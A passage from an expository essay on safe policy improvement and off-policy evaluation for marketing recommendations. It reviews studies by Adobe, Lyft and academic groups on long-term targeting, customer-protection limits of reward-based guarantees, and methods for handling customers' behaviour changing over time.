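None of these accounts mentions the paper, a confidence bound or the result of a live test. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues, 2020), a later survey of the group's work, says that Adobe Research had been "implementing" systems for several uses, including ads chosen for life-time value. Its account of the bank study reports only the offline results from 2015. According to more recent Adobe product documentation, Target's Auto-Target feature uses a random forest, and Adobe calls the same technique the "main personalization algorithm" of Automated Personalization. There seems to be no public report of how the long-term policy performed with real customers, or of Adobe using the guarantee to decide whether to deploy a policy.

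### Long-term targeting in 2026

Companies are still working on the same problem. In *Next Best Action*, Ramachandiran, Li and colleagues (2026) at the ride-hailing company Lyft study which riders should get a discount coupon in a given week. They cite the bank study as an early example of targeting for life-time value.

Ramachandiran and colleagues describe customers much more simply than the Adobe group, which used a long list of features. They put each rider into one of eight groups according to how recently she rode, how often, and how much she spent. They then estimate how a coupon changes her spending and her chance of moving to another group. Lyft hadn't handed out coupons at random, so they correct for this by estimating each rider's chance of getting one and reweighting the records. This works only if the data include everything that influenced both the coupons and the outcomes.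 Finally, they use linear programming, a standard way to find the best plan under fixed limits, to choose the policy with the highest long-term value within the coupon budget.

They trained the long-term policy on 52 weeks of data and evaluated it on the next 16. Its estimated lifetime value was 19% higher than under Lyft's past policy and 8% higher than under a greedy policy, which maximised immediate value. The long-term policy gave fewer coupons to the most loyal riders and more to new riders and valuable lapsed riders. The greedy policy prioritised dormant riders, whose immediate response was stronger, over new riders who might form a habit.

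Unlike the bank study, this Lyft study, published eleven years later, compares its results with the existing policy and quantifies the gains. However, its evidence for long-term targeting is an offline estimate from a model of rider behaviour, which the Adobe group had tried to avoid using, and it reports no confidence bound for either gain. Ramachandiran and colleagues did not run a live test but suggest one as the next step.

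### Whose interests does the guarantee protect?

The guarantee applies to whatever the company counts as a reward, which in the bank study was a click. A policy that got more clicks by showing expensive loans to people who couldn't afford them would pass the safety test, and the features included income. Even the BMW example has this problem. The slower policy holds back a discount that the greedy policy would have offered at once, which may benefit BMW but hardly helps the customer.

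Optimising for LTV can protect customers better than optimising for CTR, because customers who feel badly treated stop coming back. But this works only if they leave before the campaign ends, and it doesn't help people who keep clicking on things that are bad for them.

Theocharous and Thomas, two of the three authors, later took up the objection themselves. In *Preventing Contrast Effect Exploitation in Recommendations* (Nota, Theocharous and colleagues, 2021), they and their co-authors write that click and purchase rates "do not necessarily capture user satisfaction". They compare systems trained on such measures to "a shady used car salesman" who will use any trick to make the sale.

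By then there was a more general answer. In 2019, Thomas and five co-authors published *Preventing Undesirable Behavior of Intelligent Machines* in the journal *Science*. It sets out the *Seldonian framework*, whose name comes from Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The person using the algorithm describes each unwanted behaviour with a function g, which is positive when the behaviour occurs, and chooses an error probability δ for it. The algorithm must then satisfy

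Pr(g(π) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

for every such function. The Adobe group's definition of safety is the special case with one function, g(π) = ρ₋ − ρ(π), which is positive when the new policy performs worse than the baseline.

A bank could add a second function for missed loan payments if it recorded them for each visitor. The 2015 method cuts off large weighted values, which makes an estimate too low. This is safe when estimating a benefit, but it would understate a harm such as missed payments. The bank could avoid this problem by computing a lower bound on the share of visitors who miss no payments.

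The framework doesn't require such a condition. The algorithm's user is the bank, which can ask for a guarantee about clicks alone if that is all it cares about. Lyft's planning method similarly lets managers set a minimum number of offers for each group of customers as a fairness rule, but they don't have to, and the rule holds only as far as the model of rider behaviour is accurate.

Nota and colleagues consider how sellers can manipulate customers through the *contrast effect*, in which the things displayed around an item change how people judge it. For instance, people tend to avoid the cheapest and the most expensive option, so a salesman can promote one car by showing it between a cheaper one and a more expensive one. An online shop can do the same by displaying three products together, and software trained on sales may learn to do so without anyone intending it.

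Their method treats the chance of a purchase as the sum of the item's own appeal and a contrast effect that depends on how similar the three products are. It assumes the contrast effect follows the same curve for every item, so a regression on past sales can separate the two. The software then chooses which item to recommend based on the item's own appeal. A setting, β, controls how much contrast effects can influence that choice, where 0 means not at all and 1 gives the ordinary sales-driven algorithm.

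The researchers tested this in a simulated shop based on Amazon reviews and averaged the results over ten trials. With the ordinary algorithm, the shop sold well but kept recommending items that were not the most appealing in themselves. With β at 0.5, it sold about as much and recommended better items. The researchers had built the contrast effect into the simulator, with a shape like the one they expected, and they list checking for it in real shops as future work.

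The protection is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. The software picks an item the customer is more likely to want on its own merits, but it still looks for the pair of neighbouring products that makes her most likely to buy it. The 2020 survey has a similar tension, since Theocharous and colleagues want systems that benefit "both the marketer and the consumer", but a few pages later look forward to algorithms that can "exploit human deviations from perfect rationality".

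## Does the guarantee survive when customers' behaviour changes?

The 2015 guarantee holds only if customers keep responding to ads as they did when the company collected its records. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues warned that without this stability "our probabilistic guarantees are only approximate", but they didn't say how far off the guarantees might be. They advised practitioners to describe the problem so that as little as possible changes over time. They added that the industry's daily retraining is a response to this problem.

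Daily retraining keeps a policy up to date, but it doesn't make the guarantee hold when customers' behaviour changes. Each new policy still has to pass a test on old records, and a bound computed from a year of records describes, at best, how the policy would have performed on average over that year.

A general rise or fall in clicks is unlikely to change which policy is better. If demand halves and both the old and the new policy lose half their clicks, the better policy is still better. A change that affects the two policies differently is a bigger problem. If interest rates rise, a policy that favours mortgage ads may fall behind one that favours savings accounts, even though it did better in the past data. A company can also misjudge the new policy by comparing its past performance with a baseline that nobody has updated.

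### Why averages lag behind

Thomas, Theocharous and colleagues wrote *Predictive Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Nonstationary Decision Problems* (2017) because practitioners increasingly doubted predictions that assumed a stable environment. The 2015 guarantee assumes fixed rules for how visitors respond. In the *nonstationary* version, each episode (one visit or one visitor's trajectory) has its own rules. A policy's performance therefore depends on when it runs, so ρ(π) becomes ρ(π, i), the expected return of policy π in episode i. The task is to use the episodes so far to estimate the evaluation policy's performance in the next one.

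The difficulty depends on how the rules change. A robot's parts wear out gradually, whereas news coverage can change the public's opinion of a product overnight. If the rules changed at random in every episode, past data might not help.

The usual method computes an importance-weighted estimate for each past episode and averages them. Suppose a policy's orders per visit over four months were 0.030, 0.028, 0.026 and 0.024. The average is 0.027, but the trend points to 0.022 for the fifth month, so the average is about 23% too high. If the decline continued through the eighth month, the average would be 0.023 and the trend would point to 0.014 for the ninth, widening the gap from 0.005 to 0.009. More data usually tightens a confidence bound, but here the bound would tighten around an increasingly inaccurate estimate.

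### Forecasting the next estimate

The off-policy estimates for successive episodes form a time series, so a company can forecast the next one instead of averaging the old ones. Thomas and colleagues call this, their main contribution, "an observation that, in retrospect, is obvious". Their algorithm computes one estimate per episode, fits a forecasting model to the estimates in order, and returns the model's prediction for the next episode.

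The researchers made the forecasts with ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) models, a standard family, and fitted them with an existing software package. An ARIMA model can work with the changes between successive values, which removes a steady trend. It then predicts the next change from recent changes and forecasting errors. In the example above, every change is −0.002, so a model that had learned this pattern would predict 0.022.

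To show that customers' behaviour does change, Thomas and his colleagues collected three years of data from the website of one of Adobe's marketing customers. They measured orders per visit instead of clicks, because a click has no value unless it leads to a sale. For simplicity, they made the evaluation policy the same as the behaviour policy. Every importance weight was therefore 1, so the plot showed what visitors did without the noise that large weights add.

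Orders per visit rose substantially over the three years, so an average of past performance would have underestimated later performance. The difference between the first 500 days and the second 500 was significant in a t-test (p < 0.005). This p-value probably overstates the evidence, because a t-test assumes that days are independent and sales on neighbouring days tend to move together. Thomas and colleagues don't discuss whether the site kept the same policy for all three years. If the company retrained the policy, better targeting may explain part of the rise.

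### How much did forecasting help?

The researchers compared forecasting with averaging on four datasets. One came from a version of mountain car in which the car's engine gradually lost about 31% of its acceleration over 20,000 episodes. The other three, called DM1, DM2 and DM3, came from the websites of large companies and included some records from policies other than the one being evaluated. The table gives the root mean squared error, which measures the typical size of a prediction's error.

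| Data | Change over time | Forecast | Average of past estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | large | 17.2 | 68.2 |
| DM1 | large | 0.00334 | 0.00681 |
| DM2 | mild | 0.000248 | 0.00029 |
| DM3 | little | 0.012 | 0.012 |

Forecasting halved the error on DM1 and cut it by about 14% on DM2. It made no difference on DM3, which Thomas and colleagues take as a sign that forecasting does little harm when behaviour is stable. But the DM3 plot covers only about 200 hours, so it is weak evidence about longer periods.

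Because nobody knew the policies' true performance on the real websites, the researchers predicted each value from the earlier data and compared the prediction with the next off-policy estimate. That estimate is noisy, so even a perfect prediction would have shown an error. The noise affects both methods about equally, which keeps the comparison between them fair, but it makes the methods look more alike than they are. It could be hiding a real difference on DM3.

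Thomas and colleagues concluded that change over time appeared to be the main source of error in standard evaluations of marketing policies. That conclusion fits DM1, where forecasting removed about 76% of the mean squared error, but not DM2, where it removed 27%, or DM3. They also compared forecasting only with an average of all past data, which is easy to beat when behaviour is changing. An average of the most recent month or two would have lagged much less and might have achieved much of the gain.

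The larger limitation is that the method produces a forecast with no confidence bound, which falls short of the group's own 2015 standard. Forecasting addresses the lag in the estimates but doesn't extend the 2015 guarantee to a changing environment. Thomas and colleagues acknowledged the lack of theoretical results and hoped that others would supply them.

### A safety test for gradual change

Two of the 2017 paper's five authors later tried to supply a guarantee themselves. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, whose co-authors include Theocharous and Thomas, define safety by comparing both policies in the same future episode:

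Pr(ρ(new policy, future episode) ≥ ρ(current policy, future episode)) ≥ 1 − δ

No algorithm could provide this guarantee and still make improvements if the environment could change in any way. Chandak and colleagues therefore assume that each policy's performance over time follows a smooth curve, built from a fixed set of sine and cosine waves, plus independent noise.

Their algorithm, SPIN, estimates the policy's performance in each past episode, fits a curve through the estimates, and extends the curve to forecast future performance. It estimates the forecast's uncertainty with the *wild bootstrap*. SPIN takes the gap between each estimate and the curve, reverses the sign of about half the gaps at random, and adds them back to the curve to make an alternative history. It then fits a new curve to that history and makes a new forecast. SPIN repeats this many times and computes a confidence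 interval from the spread of forecasts.

The current policy's future performance is also uncertain, so SPIN switches only if the lower bound on the new policy's performance is above the upper bound on the current policy's. Each bound has an error probability of δ/2. Like the 2015 algorithm, SPIN uses part of its data to search for a new policy and the rest to test it.

Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN on a simulated shop where customers' interests followed a seasonal cycle, with a permitted error rate of 5%. They compared it with a similar algorithm that ignored change. These are the percentages of cases in which each algorithm violated the safety condition:

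| Speed of change | SPIN | Ignoring change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Slow | 4.7% | 19.8% |
| Medium | 6.4% | 15.3% |
| Fast | 6.6% | 11.9% |

The algorithm that ignored change did worst when change was slow. Fast change made its estimates so noisy that it seldom found enough evidence to switch policies, so it avoided most bad switches. Under slow change, its estimates looked more reliable than they were, and it switched on the basis of them. A company that ignores drift because it seems small is therefore taking a risk. SPIN improved on the original policy less than the other algorithm did when customers' interests stayed the same, but more than twice as much when they changed.

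SPIN's guarantee is weaker than the 2015 one. Its error rate approaches δ as the number of episodes grows, but no theorem limits it for the amount of data a company has, and in the table it goes slightly over 5%. SPIN also assumes that performance follows a smooth curve, which rules out sudden jumps, although the 2017 paper gave a jump in public opinion as a typical event in marketing. All the evidence comes from simulations. In the other simulation, of diabetes treatment, SPIN stayed close to its target even though performance didn't always follow the assumed kind of curve.

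### When behaviour changes suddenly

In *Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments*, Liu, Chandak and colleagues (2023) allow sudden changes, as long as the company knows when they happen. They divide time into intervals, such as weeks, and assume that rewards stay stable within each one. The company has many records from earlier weeks but only a few from the current week.

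Liu and colleagues' method, on which Thomas also worked, uses the old records only to build a model that predicts rewards. Suppose the model predicts 0.030 orders per visit for the new policy. In this week's records, after importance weighting, actual orders are 0.006 per visit below the predictions. The corrected estimate is 0.030 − 0.006 = 0.024 orders per visit. An outdated model makes the correction larger and noisier, but it doesn't make the estimate systematically too high or too low. The method also uses this week's data to rescale the old predictions, which introduces a small bias that disappears as the data grow.

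They tested the method on film ratings from about 2,000 users, divided into 24 periods of 60 days. Their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. The common alternative, a *sliding window*, pools the newest records with those from the last few periods. Its confidence intervals missed the true value far too often, even when the window included only one extra period.

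The gain would probably be smaller for web orders. In the film experiment, the reward was a user's average rating for a genre, which a model can predict quite well. An order either happens or doesn't, and if every visit had the same 3% chance of one, even a perfect model of that chance would remove only about 3% of the variance in the weighted results.

The interval also covers the policy's value in the current week, but only approximately, because it relies on a large sample. A bank that deploys the policy next week, after another change, has no guarantee. Liu and colleagues forecast future values by fitting a trend to their estimates, but their interval doesn't cover the forecast.

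### When the ads cause the change

SPIN and the method of Liu and colleagues both work best when customers' behaviour changes for reasons other than the ads themselves. But ads can also change how customers behave. In their 2020 survey, Theocharous and colleagues describe "recommendation fatigue", where people stop paying attention to ads and promotional emails that arrive too often. A policy that sends too many ads may look good when it is evaluated on records from before customers grew tired of them.

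*Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a robot that can walk or run to finish a daily task. Walking earns a reward of 8 and running earns 10, but running wears out the motors, which lowers the next day's reward for both. A method that assumes the decline has outside causes will recommend running every day, because running always earns more on the day itself.

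Their algorithm, OPEN, assumes that the rule governing change stays fixed. A policy's performance in one episode, together with the policy the company runs, must determine the probabilities for its performance in the next. OPEN uses importance weights twice. The first set estimates how the new policy would have performed in each past episode. The second corrects for the effect that running a different policy had on the next episode. Multiplying the weights for neighbouring episodes makes the problem of large weights worse.

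OPEN then learns how performance in one episode depends on performance in the previous one. Noise in the previous episode's estimate would make this relationship look weaker than it is, so OPEN first smooths that estimate using the estimate from the episode before it. This technique is called instrumental-variable regression.

In simulations, including one of air ambulances that wear out with use, OPEN generally predicted future performance better than a method designed for changes with outside causes. Its predictions could still be very noisy when the environment changed quickly. Chandak and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the estimated relationship approaches the true one as data accumulate. They don't provide a confidence bound, so a company could use OPEN to look for signs that a policy is wearing out its customers, but not to certify that the policy is safe.

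### What a bound can still promise

A strict guarantee is still possible, but only for a policy's average performance *so far*. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives a bound on this average that holds for any amount of data, however fast or suddenly performance changes. The bound also holds however often the company checks it, so recomputing it until it passes does not invalidate the guarantee. The method covers single decisions, and the changes must not result from the company's own choice of ads.

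For the policy whose orders fell from 0.030 to 0.024, such a bound would apply to the four-month average of 0.027. The company could correctly conclude from it that the average was above 0.025, even if orders fell to 0.022 the next month. To conclude anything about the next month, the company needs an assumption about how the future relates to the past.

Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, predict how a policy will do from records of the same time in earlier years. For next December, for example, they give weight only to records from earlier Decembers, and use a model of rewards to adjust for other differences between the years. They argue that estimating each period separately and then extending the trend, an approach that goes back to the 2017 paper, leaves too few records per period and makes the trend hard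 to learn.

The calendar method can make the weights on individual records much larger. If a twelfth of the records come from December, each of them counts twelve times as much, so a weight of 6.3 becomes about 76. The first bank in the 2015 study had records from only one month, so the method could not have predicted any other month's seasonal pattern. The estimate is also biased to the extent that the reward model misjudges how this December will differ from earlier ones. Shimizu and colleagues judge their method by its average squared error, which doesn't give a company a limit on the risk of any one decision.

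Better forecasting software helps only with the kinds of change it can represent. In *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments*, Ada, Martius and colleagues (2025) use a pretrained forecasting model to correct for shifts in what a system observes, such as those caused by a badly calibrated sensor. Their method assumes that the environment still works the same way, so it wouldn't help when customers start wanting different things.

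Theory published in October 2026 suggests how much a company must give up to get a guarantee about the present. In *The Price of Current-Effect Inference in Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, Sahu and Wells (2026) study a company that wants to know how much better or worse each option is now than a reference option. They show that the company must keep trying every option, even if the same one is always best, because old observations go out of date. Halving the width of the confidence intervals makes the extra loss from this about four times as large in a stable environment, and about eight times as large when performance drifts quickly but steadily.

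The company must also know in advance how fast performance can change. Sahu and Wells prove that a method generally can't learn this rate from the data while keeping its intervals valid and narrow and its losses low. Even if nothing has changed, the company may have tried the weaker options too rarely to rule out a recent change.

The bank policies from 2015 would have done a little of this testing automatically. With ε set to 0.1 and seven offers, each of the six offers that a policy didn't favour for a visitor would still have appeared on about 1.7% of visits. The first bank recorded about 200,000 visits in a month, so each of these offers would have appeared on roughly 110 visits a day and received five or six clicks at a click rate of 5%.
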